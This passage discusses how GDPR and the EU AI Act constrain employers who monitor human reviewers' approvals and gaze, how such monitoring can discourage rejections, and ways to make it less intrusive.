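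The rules on automated decisions can protect reviewers as well as the people they assess. The GDPR probably restricts an employer from dismissing a reviewer solely because software flagged their approvals. In the example at the start, 72% of those flags would be wrong. The AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, so software that scored reviewers might need human oversight under Article 14.

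Gaze records are more intrusive than review times. A webcam used to estimate which line someone is reading also films their face and possibly their home, and eye movements can reveal signs of illness. The GDPR gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify people. Gaze coordinates do not automatically fall into either category, but they could if an employer used them to recognise someone or infer a medical condition. The AI Act also bans most workplace systems that infer emotions from biometric data. This ban could cover software that uses eye movements to detect frustration, though estimating where a reviewer looked does not in itself infer an emotion.

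Monitoring can also discourage the rejections it is meant to encourage. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely overruled the algorithm, because they feared punishment for mistakes. A company that logs and questions every rejection but not every approval gives its reviewers a similar incentive to approve. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse data on reviewers in performance evaluations, and Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use.

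An organisation can make the monitoring less intrusive by reporting results for teams instead of individuals and deleting detailed records after calibration. It could also track the eyes of a few volunteers in a short study, test whether scrolling or opening files predicts what they looked at, and, if so, log only those actions for everyone else. The volunteers might read more carefully than their colleagues, so the organisation would still need to plant errors in ordinary work to check that the logged actions predict missed errors.
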